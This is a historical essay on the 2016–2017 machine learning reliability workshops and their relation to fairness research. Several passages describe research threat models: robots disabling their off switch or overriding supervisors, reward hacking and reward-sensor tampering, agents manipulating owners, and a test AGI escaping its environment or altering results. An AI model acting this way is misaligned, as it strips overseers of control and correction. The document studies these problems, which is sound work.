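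Here *x* is the input, *y* is the correct answer, and 𝔼 is the average over cases drawn from the distribution. Ordinary training makes the first quantity small. Users experience the second, and nothing guarantees it is close to the first.

A speech recogniser that gets 2% of words wrong for 90% of its users and 20% wrong for the other 10% would have an average error of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If its maker then launched the same recogniser, unchanged, in a country where the two groups are equally common, the average error would rise to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

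If the developers know the new mixture, they can predict this figure from their old data by importance weighting, one of the methods that Amodei and colleagues review. They weight each training case by the ratio of its frequency in *Q* to its frequency in *P*. Cases from the larger group get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and cases from the smaller group get 0.5/0.1, which is 5. The weighted average is again 11%. But the method assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same, which nobody can test without labelled data from deployment. It also becomes unstable when *P* and *Q* are far apart, because a few rare cases carry most of the weight. If the smaller group had been absent from training, weighting could not estimate its error.

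The same calculation shows a disparity between groups, even if the company never launches anywhere else. A tenth of the users have ten times the error rate of everyone else and account for more than half of all mistakes (2.0 of the 3.8 percentage points). Researchers at FAT/ML would have called this a fairness problem. The average error cannot exceed 20%, the rate for the worse-served group, however the mixture of the two groups changes. A developer who reduces that rate therefore protects the product against any change in the mixture and also treats the group better.

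Neither fairness nor discrimination appears in any of the three calls. This is surprising because in December the organisers asked how to handle training data that depends on the system's own behaviour, and gave the example of users who respond to changes in it. Users who leave because of bad service are one such case.

### Value learning and when to ask first

In an everyday case of value learning, a driving system infers from drivers' behaviour how to balance speed, comfort and safety. For an advanced system, Taylor and colleagues imagine researchers asking for plans to cure Parkinson's disease. The researchers would approve of renting computers to search efficiently for remedies, but not of covering the world with robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere, though both plans pursue the stated goal.

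Suppose an agent that manages a company's computers is considering whether to delete some old files. Deleting them is worth +10 if the owner no longer needs them and −100 if the owner does. The agent gives the good case a probability of 0.8, so its expected values are:

- *Delete at once*: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12.
- *Ask first*, at a cost of 1 for the delay, and delete only with permission: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 7.
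- *Do nothing*: 0.

The agent asks because it is unsure what the owner wants, even though nobody has given it a rule about asking. If *p* is the probability that the owner needs the files, deleting at once is worth 10 − 110*p* and asking is worth 9 − 10*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.01, so an agent that is more than 99% sure the owner doesn't need the files will delete them without asking. This makes mistaken confidence dangerous, so value learning depends on the work under the awareness heading.

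In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the December organisers, worked with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell on the related problem of a robot that can disable its off switch before a person presses it. If the robot is certain that its estimate of the objective is correct, being switched off is just an obstacle. If it is uncertain, it can treat a press of the switch as evidence that its estimate was wrong. They concluded that machines with an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives are safer, which offers a way round Bostrom's argument about self-preservation.

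The calculation also depends on the person. The 2017 organisers asked, under the heading of human factors, what happens if the humans are "suboptimal or even adversarial". A present-day case is a driver who stops watching the road because the car usually drives well. In the file example, if the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth 7 − 28*e*, which falls to zero when the owner is wrong a quarter of the time. Above that error rate, the agent does best to leave the files alone without asking. With different payoffs, an agent could do best to override a supervisor it considers unreliable.

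Later researchers have mostly worked on this weakness. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary kinds of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot will never disable the switch if the human is fully rational. If the human's rationality is limited, as every real supervisor's is, uncertainty is necessary to keep the robot from disabling the switch, but the paper does not show that it is sufficient.

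### Reward hacking

Present-day examples of reward hacking mostly lead to lost money or embarrassment. Amodei and colleagues describe an advertising system that shows popular advertisements in larger type. The larger type attracts more clicks, so a brief burst of popularity can make an advertisement permanently dominant, and clicks stop measuring which advertisements are useful. They also imagine a designer who notices that a cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and who rewards it for using bleach, which leads the robot to pour bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

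A more autonomous agent could interfere with whatever computes its reward, such as a sensor that counts the score. Amodei and colleagues warn that if a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Taylor and colleagues add that the problem gets worse as systems become more capable, since a cleverer game-playing system is better at finding glitches that raise its score. This is the strongest reason to distinguish reward hacking from ordinary bugs, which usually become rarer as a system improves.

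*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, his fellow 2017 organiser Smitha Milli and others, connects this problem to value learning. Their agent treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In unfamiliar situations, it becomes uncertain about what the designer wanted and can act cautiously.

### Where *Concrete Problems* places fairness

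Amodei and five colleagues published *Concrete Problems* in the same month as the first workshop. They wrote in the introduction that they "strongly support" work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but they focused on accidents, in which a designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. Fairness returns near the end in a list of "related problems in safety", with privacy, security, abuse, transparency and policy. They ask one question about it, how to make sure that systems don't discriminate, and cite six references, including the definition of fairness by Dwork, Hardt and others. They expected "fruitful intersection" between these subjects and their own. In the same part of the paper they describe MIRI's work as more philosophical than theirs, so they placed themselves between the two communities.

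"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes building a speech recogniser that accurately estimates its own uncertainty and testing it on noisy and accented speech, because systems at the time were usually overconfident when they got such speech wrong. The paper presents this as an experiment on distributional shift, but it also concerns societal impact, since these errors mean worse service for people with those accents.

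The separation probably had more to do with the critics the paper was meant to answer than with any view about fairness. Olah wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that most earlier discussion of AI safety risks had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and needed grounding in real machine learning research. Research on discrimination already dealt with existing systems, so it did not have this problem.

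### A fairness method from robustness

At ICML 2018, Liang, who had co-organised both 2016 workshops, helped make the connection that the calls had left out. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, which he wrote with Hashimoto, Srivastava and others, begins with speech recognisers that have high overall accuracy but do badly on minority accents. For this it cites a speech-system paper whose first author was Amodei.

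They treat the population as a mixture of *K* groups. Group *k* has a share α<sub>k</sub> of the users and its own distribution *P*<sub>k</sub>, and the developer knows neither. Ordinary training minimises the average loss,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,\mathbb{E}_{P_k}[\ell(f;Z)],$$

where *Z* is one user's query. A group with a small share hardly affects this sum. Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to minimise the loss of the worst-off group, and connected this aim to John Rawls, the philosopher who argued that a just society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible.

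The average becomes more misleading over time because dissatisfied users leave. In the speech example, suppose the product starts with 900 users from the larger group and 100 from the smaller, and that 2% and 20% of them, respectively, leave after the first round. With no new arrivals, 882 and 80 remain, and the average error falls from 3.8% to 3.5% because some of the people the product served worst have gone. The next version then has even less data from the smaller group. Hashimoto and colleagues call this disparity amplification, and they proved that ordinary training can produce it even when the groups start out equal in size and error.

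Their remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst distribution within a set distance of the observed data. The developer does not need to know anyone's group. It is enough to guess a lower limit, α<sub>min</sub>, on the smallest group's share and set the distance (strictly, a radius in a measure called chi-squared divergence) to

$$r=\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}}-1\right)^2.$$

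The radius is 1 if no group can be smaller than half the population, and 81 if a group may be as small as a tenth. At this size, the set includes each group's own distribution, so the worst-case loss is at least as high as any group's loss. Reducing it lowers the upper bound on every group's loss. In practice, the method sets a cutoff, ignores every case with a loss below it, and squares the amount by which each remaining loss exceeds it. With a cutoff of 1, losses of 0.5, 2 and 4 count as 0, 1 and 9.

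In a simulation with two groups, ordinary training was fair at first, but in most runs accuracy for the minority group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. The robust method kept that group's accuracy at about 80%. The researchers also trained text-completion systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard-American English, and asked 1,000 online workers to type tweets with their help. The robust method raised median satisfaction on the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the proportion willing to continue from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight loss for the other group. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers assigned the dialects to the workers and simulated the effect on user numbers over time from the survey answers.

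Hashimoto and colleagues called the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the "minority" it protects may not be a group that has historically faced discrimination. In the speech example, for instance, if the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the worst distribution contains only mistakes, and nearly half of those come from the well-served majority. They also noted a conflict with another kind of robustness. Statisticians often protect a model from corrupted data by discarding outliers, but a small group that the model serves badly can look just like outliers. The organisers had put corrupted data under robustness, so two aims under that heading could conflict, and discarding outliers could harm the minority.

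Preethi Lahoti and colleagues continued this line of work in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020), as did *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024) more recently. On the reliability side, Koh, Sagawa, Liang and colleagues published *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in practice. According to *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the methods they tried included a robust optimisation that targets the worst-performing group.

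### What the shared vocabulary gained and lost

The clearest gain was a place to publish. CSER, a co-sponsor, counts 29 "cutting-edge papers in AI safety" at the December workshop, and says that such workshops embed safety in the wider field. CSER had reason to be generous with the label, because a paper on corrupted data or changing conditions also fitted the call, and its writers may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. That ambiguity was useful. Researchers could submit a short technical paper (up to four pages in 2017) without declaring a position on superintelligence, and reviewers could judge its mathematics or experiments. The December panel had a similarly practical question, listed by NeurIPS as *What are the challenges to making machine learning reliable in practice?*

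The vocabulary also reached the fairness community's conference, FAT\*, where Saria and Subbaswamy gave a tutorial in 2019 on methods for safe and reliable machine learning. They connected these methods to fairness, transparency and interpretability, using bank loans, prison sentences, medical decisions and hiring as examples.

Turning the worries into technical questions left out harms that a system's owner knowingly accepts. The definition of an accident starts from what the designer intended, so if a lender knows that its model refuses good applicants from poor districts and keeps it because it is profitable, the refusals don't count as an accident. The value-learning question has a similar limit. The organisers asked how to make sure that a system reflects "the values of the humans who use it", but the user in this case is the lender, so even a perfect solution would serve the lender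 rather than the applicants who live with the result.

Amodei and colleagues consider outsiders to some extent, describing side effects as harm to other people's interests and suggesting that an agent should understand everyone it affects. But they treat this as a design problem, whereas the applicant might need a regulator, a court or a competing lender. An error rate shows how much worse one group fares, but not who had the power to approve the system or whether the people it harmed could refuse it.

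Other researchers later returned to these limits. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) keeps robustness, monitoring and alignment as headings and adds "systemic safety". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the original five problems with real cases and looks for aspects of each that the technical categories don't adequately address.

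## Who organised, funded and spoke at the reliability workshops

Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, and Adrian Weller of Cambridge organised all three reliability workshops. Seven other people each helped organise one or two of them. ICML's *Workshop Program* (2017) lists the 2017 organisers as Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Weller and Milli.

| Organiser | Affiliation | ICML, June 2016 | NIPS, December 2016 | ICML, August 2017 |
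|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | yes | yes | yes |
| Adrian Weller | Cambridge | yes | yes | yes |
| Percy Liang | Stanford | yes | yes | no |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Berkeley | no | yes | yes |
| Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State | yes | no | no |
| Andrew Critch | MIRI | yes | no | no |
| Jessica Taylor | MIRI | yes | no | no |
| David Duvenaud | Toronto | no | yes | no |
| Smitha Milli | Berkeley | no | no | yes |

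Critch and Taylor, the only organisers who worked for a safety institute, helped with only the first workshop. After that, the organisers' closest link to the safety community was the University of California, Berkeley, where Hadfield-Menell and Milli worked with Stuart Russell on whether a robot would let people switch it off. University researchers could probably present this subject to a machine learning conference more easily than an independent institute could, though the change may only reflect who had time.

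In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, slides for a session that August, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) assumed that future AI might be "substantially similar to present-day machine learning systems" and that AGI might come soon. On those assumptions, MIRI had its own reason to be at ICML, because researchers there were already developing the methods it worried about.

### MIRI's colloquium series

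Just before the first reliability workshop, held in New York on 23 June 2016, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute hosted three weeks of talks and small working groups in Berkeley. According to MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI*, the programme ran from 27 May to 17 June, "ending the day before ICML". People applied to attend the Berkeley programme, and MIRI charged nothing and paid some travel costs. It wanted attendees to start research projects on technical questions that seemed tractable at the time.

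The four themes of the series resemble the headings in the workshops' calls for papers:

- *Transparency* was about how well people can understand a system's internal states, which they need to do to monitor it.
- *Robustness and error-tolerance* was about making systems fail "gracefully and detectably". The calls cover this under robustness and awareness.
- *Preference specification* was about getting a system to do what people mean, which is close to value learning.
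- *Agent models and multi-agent dilemmas* was about systems whose actions change their surroundings, a problem that the June call raises under robustness.

Three of the six June organisers (Dietterich, Taylor and Critch) spoke in the series. Hadfield-Menell also spoke, presenting the off-switch research. He said a robot should be both corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and at least lets its programmers turn it off, and functional, meaning that it does something useful. A machine that turns itself off immediately is corrigible but not functional. He argued that a robot will lack one of these properties if it has no uncertainty about what a person wants and that person makes even slight mistakes.

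Many talks were explicitly about very advanced AI. Jim Babcock discussed how to test an AGI in a closed environment when it might tamper with that environment to reach the internet or alter its test results. Tom Everitt of the Australian National University talked about "wireheading", in which an agent interferes with its own reward sensor. He proposed an agent that uses the reward signal to learn what it should value, and whose actions are limited in a way that removes its incentive to interfere.

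Other speakers discussed present-day systems. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan talked about trading programs in financial markets, and Francesca Rossi of IBM asked how machines that look after children or advise doctors could act in morally acceptable ways. None of the eighteen speakers named in the programme mentioned discrimination in their titles or abstracts.

### Who paid

In the call for the December workshop, Steinhardt thanked Open Philanthropy, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence for their sponsorship. The last two were based at Cambridge, where Weller worked. The organisers named no sponsors in their calls for the two ICML workshops.

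Neither the December call nor CSER's page about the workshop gives a funding amount. A grant for a different NIPS workshop, "Machine Learning and Computer Security", gives some idea of the scale. Good Ventures, the foundation that worked with Open Philanthropy, reports giving Stanford $2,539 for that event. This could have paid for a few speakers' flights, which NIPS did not cover, but it seems unlikely to have determined the programme.

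Good Ventures places this grant within Open Philanthropy's work on potential risks from advanced AI, although the workshop's title mentions only computer security. Open Philanthropy evidently thought that research on attacks against current systems would help with the long-term risks, and it could have supported reliability for the same reason.

### The programme in Barcelona

NIPS scheduled twelve talks and a panel in Room 113 on Friday 9 December 2016. The conference website lists four of the talks as invited: Zinkevich's *Rules for Reliable Machine Learning* (2016), Goodfellow's *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016), Dragan's *Learning Reliable Objectives* (2016) and an untitled one by Tygar (2016). It lists Suciu's *Summoning Demons* (2016) as contributed. Those four invited talks had half an hour each and Suciu's had fifteen minutes. Judging by length, seven of the twelve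 talks were probably invited and five contributed.

| Time | Speaker | Talk | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 am | Zinkevich | Rules for Reliable Machine Learning | 30 min | engineering |
| 9.30 am | Sculley | What's your ML Test Score? | 15 min | engineering |
| 10.30 am | Mansour | Robust Learning and Inference | 30 min | adversaries |
| 11 am | Hill | Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference | 30 min | statistics |
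| 11.30 am | Liu | Robust Covariate Shift Classification Using Multiple Feature Views | 15 min | distributional shift |
| 1.15 pm | Tygar | (no title) | 30 min | security |
| 1.45 pm | Goodfellow | Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training | 30 min | security |
| 2.15 pm | Suciu | Summoning Demons | 15 min | security |
| 3.30 pm | Dragan | Learning Reliable Objectives | 30 min | value learning |
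| 4 pm | Kochenderfer | Building and validating an aircraft collision avoidance system | 30 min | engineering |
| 4.30 pm | Schrijvers | Online Prediction with Selfish Experts | 15 min | game theory |
| 4.45 pm | Sculley | TensorFlow Debugger | 15 min | engineering |

Four talks were about people who attack a system or corrupt its data. Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, was an authority on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Adversarial training adds such inputs, with the correct answers, to the training data. Suciu spoke about exploitable bugs in machine learning.

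In the most detailed abstract, Yishay Mansour described a game between a predictor and an adversary who corrupts the predictor's input using one of a fixed set of modification rules. The adversary chooses the rule either in advance or after seeing the original input, and can do much more damage in the second case. Suppose a spammer has two disguises, one that fools a filter on half of all messages and another that fools it on the other half. Using one disguise throughout gets half the messages past the filter, but choosing a disguise for each message gets all of them through.

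Mansour and his co-authors found efficient methods that are close to the best possible for both versions. But their guarantee depends on the adversary having a finite set of rules, and a real attacker may invent a new one. This limits how much the result would help against an adversary much cleverer than the system's designers, the case that most worries the safety community.

Anca Dragan gave the only invited talk with a title about value learning, although the organisers had given that subject its own heading in the call. She worked on human-robot interaction at Berkeley and had co-written the off-switch paper with Hadfield-Menell. Mykel Kochenderfer spoke on aircraft collision avoidance, which is safety in the ordinary engineering sense. None of the invited talk titles refers to human-level or superhuman AI.

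### Twenty-nine papers "in AI safety"

CSER described the 29 papers at the December workshop as "in AI safety", while the organisers wrote in the conference abstract that they wanted to strengthen "reliability engineering". Eight of the papers can be identified, if the five contributed talks came from accepted papers. Of those five talks, two are about engineering, and one each is about security, distributional shift and game theory. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, names the other three papers, which she selected as relevant to long-term safety.

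Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike wrote about an agent that learns what its reward is while trying to earn as much of it as possible. Such an agent has an incentive to manipulate what it learns. For example, a household robot might ask its owner how tidy the house should be. It could earn more reward by persuading the owner to settle for a messy house, which takes less work, than by finding out what the owner wants. They discussed ways to reduce this incentive.

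Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell studied the disadvantages of robots that comply with people in the off-switch game. A robot that always obeys can cause harm, though the danger is less obvious than with a robot that resists being switched off. For example, a self-driving car that always stops on command would stop in fast traffic if a panicked passenger told it to.

Zachary Lipton and colleagues wrote about agents that forget past disasters. An agent that learns by trial and error has fewer accidents as it improves, so accidents make up less and less of its recent experience. Eventually it forgets to avoid them and repeats the mistake. Lipton and colleagues gave the agent a second model, called "intrinsic fear", that estimates how likely each situation is to lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. Krakovna listed the paper under long-term safety, but the method would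 be equally useful for a delivery robot.

Two of these three papers came from people who had taken part in the Berkeley colloquium series that summer, where Armstrong, Leike, Hadfield-Menell and Russell had all spoken. The colloquium and the workshop therefore shared more than organisers, and the workshop let safety researchers present their work to other machine learning researchers.

Three long-term papers out of 29 is about a tenth. The true share could be higher, because Krakovna listed only "some papers", and her choice makes the eight identified papers a biased sample. She wrote that the workshop "also covered long-term problems", which suggests that they were only part of it. Her use of "AI safety" included interpretability and law, which she called near-term safety issues. CSER's label is defensible in that broad sense, since a paper on debugging can make a system safer. But a reader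 of CSER's page could easily think that all 29 papers dealt with the dangers of advanced AI, and the known titles do not support that. The organisers' term, reliability, fits the programme better.

### The two ICML workshops

Less is known about who spoke at the ICML workshops. Steinhardt named the organisers but no speakers in his June 2016 call, and the 2017 ICML programme has no timetable for the reliability workshop.

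In *Making Netflix Machine Learning Algorithms Reliable*, a talk that survives as slides, Jebara and Basilico (2017) described systems that recommend films and programmes. Netflix had grown from six million members in the United States in 2006 to more than 100 million in over 190 countries, which greatly changed the population its models served. The speakers said the goal was to maximise members' satisfaction and retention. They said Netflix uses A/B tests, which compare versions of a system on different groups of users, to check that an approach works on average.

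As in the speech recogniser example, an average can hide poor service to a minority, whose members may then leave. Netflix therefore had a practical interest in a problem fairness researchers would recognise, though the word "fairness" does not appear in the surviving slides.

The four organisers of the 2017 workshop recruited through technical mailing lists. Weller sent their final call to a list for researchers on uncertainty in AI, and a subscriber forwarded it to a list on imprecise probability, recommending "the robustness aspects" in particular. Reviewers could see who had written each paper, and the organisers offered two deadlines so that authors could arrange travel to Sydney. Neither arrangement would have done much to reach researchers outside these technical fields.

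### Which communities met

The workshops brought together security specialists, engineers, safety researchers such as Armstrong and Leike, and Dragan, who worked on human-robot interaction. Some participants belonged to more than one of these groups. Hadfield-Menell, for example, worked on both human-robot interaction and long-term safety.

Goodfellow's later work suggests that research on security and research on long-term safety could inform each other. In December 2017 he spoke at NIPS again, at the Aligned AI workshop, which the Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* describes as a "more long-term-focused version" of the reliability workshop. He argued, much as Amodei and colleagues had, that an advanced agent may find inputs that fool its own reward function even if nobody is attacking it.

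He also argued that an agent's uncertainty about human preferences would not be enough protection. This is a serious objection to the off-switch approach, in which a robot defers to people because it is unsure what they want. Adversarial examples often make a model confident in a wrong answer, so a robot could be confident but wrong about human preferences.

None of the known organisers or speakers at the reliability workshops came from the fairness community. Hardt, Barocas, Friedler and Wallach all took part in FAT/ML in 2014, but none of them is among the nine organisers or the named speakers. None of the eight identified papers is about discrimination, although the other 21 may include one that is.

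Kim, Malioutov and Varshney held their interpretability workshop in New York on 23 June 2016, the same day as the first reliability workshop (*Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*). Interpretability had been the most promising common subject at the 2015 symposium, but researchers now had to choose between the two events or move between rooms. In 2017 the interpretability workshop, which Weller co-organised, took place the day before the reliability workshop, so researchers could attend both.

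On the day of the 2017 reliability workshop at ICML in Sydney, Richard Nock and Cheng Soon Ong ran a workshop next door called Human in the Loop Machine Learning. Its topics included "privacy, bias, fairness", so it was a more obvious place to discuss discrimination.

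## Law, public opinion and kinds of intelligence: NIPS events of 2016 and 2017

The reliability workshops kept to technical questions that machine learning researchers could answer themselves, but three other events at NIPS in 2016 and 2017 relied on outside disciplines. One brought in lawyers. At another, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, presented research on public opinion. At the third, two psychologists, a biologist and a political theorist spoke alongside AI researchers.

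### The law symposium and its sponsors

Adrian Weller, Thomas Grant, Conrad McDonnell and Jatinder Singh held a symposium on machine learning and the law in Barcelona on 8 December 2016, the day before the reliability workshop. The call for papers, *NIPS 2016 Symposium on Machine Learning and the Law* (Weller, 2016), listed privacy, liability, transparency and fairness as themes. The 2015 symposium's four areas had also included privacy and liability, but the other two were military robotics and employment. The examples in the 2016 call were a bank loan, a self-driving car, and a prediction of whether a prisoner would reoffend after release.

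*Machine Learning and the Law*, held at NIPS, was meant to tell machine learning researchers about new legislation, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and to help lawyers and technical researchers form better policy together. According to the abstract on the conference website, the GDPR introduces a "right to explanation". The organisers accepted legal arguments, thought pieces and surveys of published work as well as technical papers, so a lawyer who had never written a machine learning paper could contribute, which would have been difficult at the reliability workshops.

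Much of the money came from institutions concerned with the far future. Weller thanked CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which also sponsored the reliability workshop the next day, and CSER's *NIPS 2016* (2016) also lists the law firm Clifford Chance. CSER described the themes as "privacy, liability, and regulation of data", leaving out fairness and transparency, the two closest to the fairness community, though it may only have been shortening the list.

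According to NeurIPS, the symposium ran from 2 pm to 9.30 pm, at the same time as one on recurrent neural networks and one on deep learning that Yann LeCun helped to organise. People who came to hear about law chose it over two popular technical subjects, so they were probably already interested in it.

No full programme is available, and CSER names only the four organisers as speakers. The best account is *NIPS ML in the Law symposium 2016 notes* by gcr (2017), an attendee, which covers the second session and the first panel. The notes are an informal paraphrase with gaps, and gcr did not record which panellist said what.

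### Three meanings of discrimination

Aaron Roth explained how a machine learning system can be unfair without anyone intending it. Its data may record arrests when the designer wants to predict crimes. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its past refusals limit its data. A test score may mean something different in a group whose members pay for tutors. There is also always less data about minorities.

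Roth also argued that fairness requires giving up some accuracy. According to gcr, he said that no solution is best on every measure, so someone has to choose how much. He added that this trade-off is not unique to algorithms, which only make it possible to analyse the choice formally.

Krishna Gummadi defined discrimination as wrongfully putting people at a relative disadvantage based on their membership of a socially salient group, such as a race or gender. He assigned the parts of this definition to different disciplines. Political and social scientists can say which groups are salient, economists and lawyers can say what counts as a disadvantage, and moral philosophers can say when it is wrongful. Computer scientists have to work out when a decision is "based on" membership. Gummadi distinguished three problems:

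- *Disparate treatment*: two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as race, get different decisions.
- *Disparate mistreatment*: the system makes more errors for one group than for another, like the speech recogniser with a 2% error rate for most users and 20% for the rest.
- *Disparate impact*: one group gets favourable decisions less often, because the training data contain past discrimination.

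Removing race from the data prevents only the first. For the others, Gummadi proposed adding constraints to the training process. One requires equal average losses for the groups. The other requires equal rates of favourable decisions,

$$P(\hat{y}=1\mid s=1)=P(\hat{y}=1\mid s=0),$$

where ŷ = 1 is a favourable decision and *s* records which group a person belongs to.

An invented example shows how these requirements interact. A college has 900 applicants from a majority group, who all have private tutors, and 100 from a minority, who have none. In both groups, test scores are spread evenly from 1,000 to 1,500. Because tutoring inflates scores, majority students succeed at the college only if they scored at least 1,300, while minority students succeed if they scored at least 1,100.

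| Score needed for admission | Wrong decisions, majority | Wrong decisions, minority | Admission rates, majority and minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 for everyone | 0 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 40% and 40% |
| 1,200 for everyone | 180 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 60% and 60% |
| 1,300 for the majority, 1,100 for the minority | 0 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 40% and 80% |

A system that ignores group membership and minimises total errors will set the cutoff at 1,300 for everyone. It makes 40 mistakes, but all of them are rejections of minority applicants who would have succeeded, and it would pass a check on admission rates. A cutoff of 1,200 avoids all three of Gummadi's problems, since each group has a 20% error rate, but it raises the number of mistakes to 200. Separate cutoffs for each group remove every mistake, but two applicants with 1,200 points then get different decisions because of their group.

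Gummadi noted that systems may be more accurate if they can use the sensitive attribute, and that designers might drop the equal-rates requirement when the data are unbiased. Both points favour separate scores in this example. But a college would also need to know whether a court would allow separate scores, which it can't learn by training a model.

The law does not fully settle the matter either. Gummadi described an American rule of thumb under which one group's selection rate should be at least 70% or 80% of another's. At 80%, an employer that hires half of its male applicants should hire at least 40% of its female applicants. Critics object that unequal outcomes can sometimes be justified, and supporters answer that the law already lets employers plead business necessity.

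Sara Hajian, who spoke about discovering discrimination in data, urged researchers to start from the legal community's definition of fairness before inventing their own. This is sensible advice, and gcr took it as a warning against technical people who "fly in and fix everything". But American law has doctrines against both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and these can conflict, so researchers who borrow from it still have to choose between them.

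### Explanations that people can contest

The panel spent much of its time on what counts as a sufficient explanation. One panellist suggested borrowing the objective standard of reasonableness that common-law courts apply in private law. An explanation would then be sufficient if a reasonable person would accept it, even if the individual concerned was still unhappy.

One contributor also argued that people whose lives are significantly affected by an automated decision should know that a machine is deciding, have meaningful information about its logic, and learn what the decision means for them. Under European law, companies that could not supply this information would face fines of 4% of revenue. The contributor reasoned that people need to be able to test a decision in order to contest it, and that decisions will become more reliable if people can challenge them.

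LeCun had argued at the 2015 symposium that interpretability mattered mainly for robustness. The law panel gave a better answer to this than anyone at the symposium is known to have given. It treated people's right to challenge a decision as a separate reason for explanations, and expected reliability to follow from that right.

Another panellist pointed out that without a way to tell correct explanations from wrong ones, different groups will reverse-engineer a system and come to believe different accounts of its behaviour.

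The programme covered fairness, privacy and liability, and fairness researchers gave full talks at one of these joint events, apparently for the first time. Funding came from the long-term safety field, but no known speaker did. The most futuristic example in the call was a self-driving car, and gcr recorded nothing about systems more capable than people, though someone may have raised the subject later in the evening.

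### A lunchtime session on public opinion

The next day's workshop programme included *People and machines*, a session on the public's opinion of machine learning. Peter Donnelly, Jessica Montgomery, Susannah Odell, Sabine Hauert, Zoubin Ghahramani and Katherine Gorman organised it as part of a Royal Society project on machine learning (NIPS, 2016). A long question period followed the talks.

The organisers thought the public heard too much about job losses and accidents with autonomous machines. Like the 2015 organisers, they wanted researchers to join the discussion. One sentence of their abstract listed privacy and stereotyping alongside interpretability and robustness as challenges that researchers were already working on. None of the reliability workshops' own calls came as close to combining fairness and reliability.

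Donnelly was to chair. Hauert was to speak on the public's views, Ghahramani on how research could address social concerns, and Gorman on explaining research to the public. The reliability workshop had no talks between 11.45 am and 1.15 pm, so its audience could have heard Hauert and Ghahramani over lunch.

An attendee's notes, *NIPS 2016 Symposium on People and machines* (2016), list a different speaker, Odell, for a talk on opinion surveys and storytelling. A last-minute schedule change may explain this. The note-taker missed the start of the talk and warned that the "hastily-captured notes are not accurate". Readers can check the figures against the published survey, *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017), which the polling company Ipsos MORI carried out for the Royal Society. Interviewers visited 978 people aged 15 and over in their homes between 22 January and 8 February 2016.

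| Finding | Attendee's notes | Published survey |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard the term "machine learning" | 9% | 9% |
| Had heard of computers that recognise speech and answer questions | 70% | 76% |
| Had heard of driverless vehicles | 75% | 75% |
| Got their information from mainstream media | 75% | 75% of those who had heard of any example, 68% of everyone |

The 70% is probably a slip by the speaker or the note-taker. The three-quarters who learned about these systems from mainstream media are a share of the people who had heard of at least one of the survey's eight examples, not of the whole public. The 9% is accurate, but it greatly understates how much people knew of the technology, since 89% recognised at least one example.

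The published survey also shows how much opinions depended on what a system was for. Overall, 29% thought the benefits of machine learning outweighed the risks, 29% thought the opposite, and 36% thought they were equal. But 61% saw more benefit than risk in facial recognition that catches criminals on CCTV, and only 22% did in military robots that make their own decisions. Facial recognition was the most popular of the eight uses, but the question did not mention that a system that makes more errors for one group could lead the police to suspect innocent members of it.

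People also disagreed about liability, which Ian Kerr had discussed at the 2015 symposium. When machine learning goes wrong, 32% would blame the organisation that the operator and machine work for, 20% the manufacturer, and 3% the machine itself.

Ipsos MORI also held discussion groups, in which participants worried that machines could harm them, replace them, depersonalise their experiences or restrict their choices. Members of the Oxford group accepted that an algorithm might decide on a mortgage, but wanted to know which criteria they had failed. One said that without a reason "I can't change anything", an argument close to the law panel's.

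The event covered jobs, privacy, stereotyping and reliability. It had little room for superhuman AI because the Royal Society had limited its project to current uses and those expected within five to ten years. None of the planned speakers is known for work on long-term safety or discrimination.

### Kinds of intelligence

In December 2017, Weller and Ghahramani helped organise a symposium on a much wider subject in Long Beach, California. The other organisers were José Hernández-Orallo, Tomaso Poggio and Matthew Crosby, according to NIPS's *Kinds of intelligence*. According to TWiML Talk's *Kinds of Intelligence w/ Jose Hernandez-Orallo* (2018), Hernández-Orallo was a professor in Valencia and a fellow of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where he worked on a project with the same name as the symposium.

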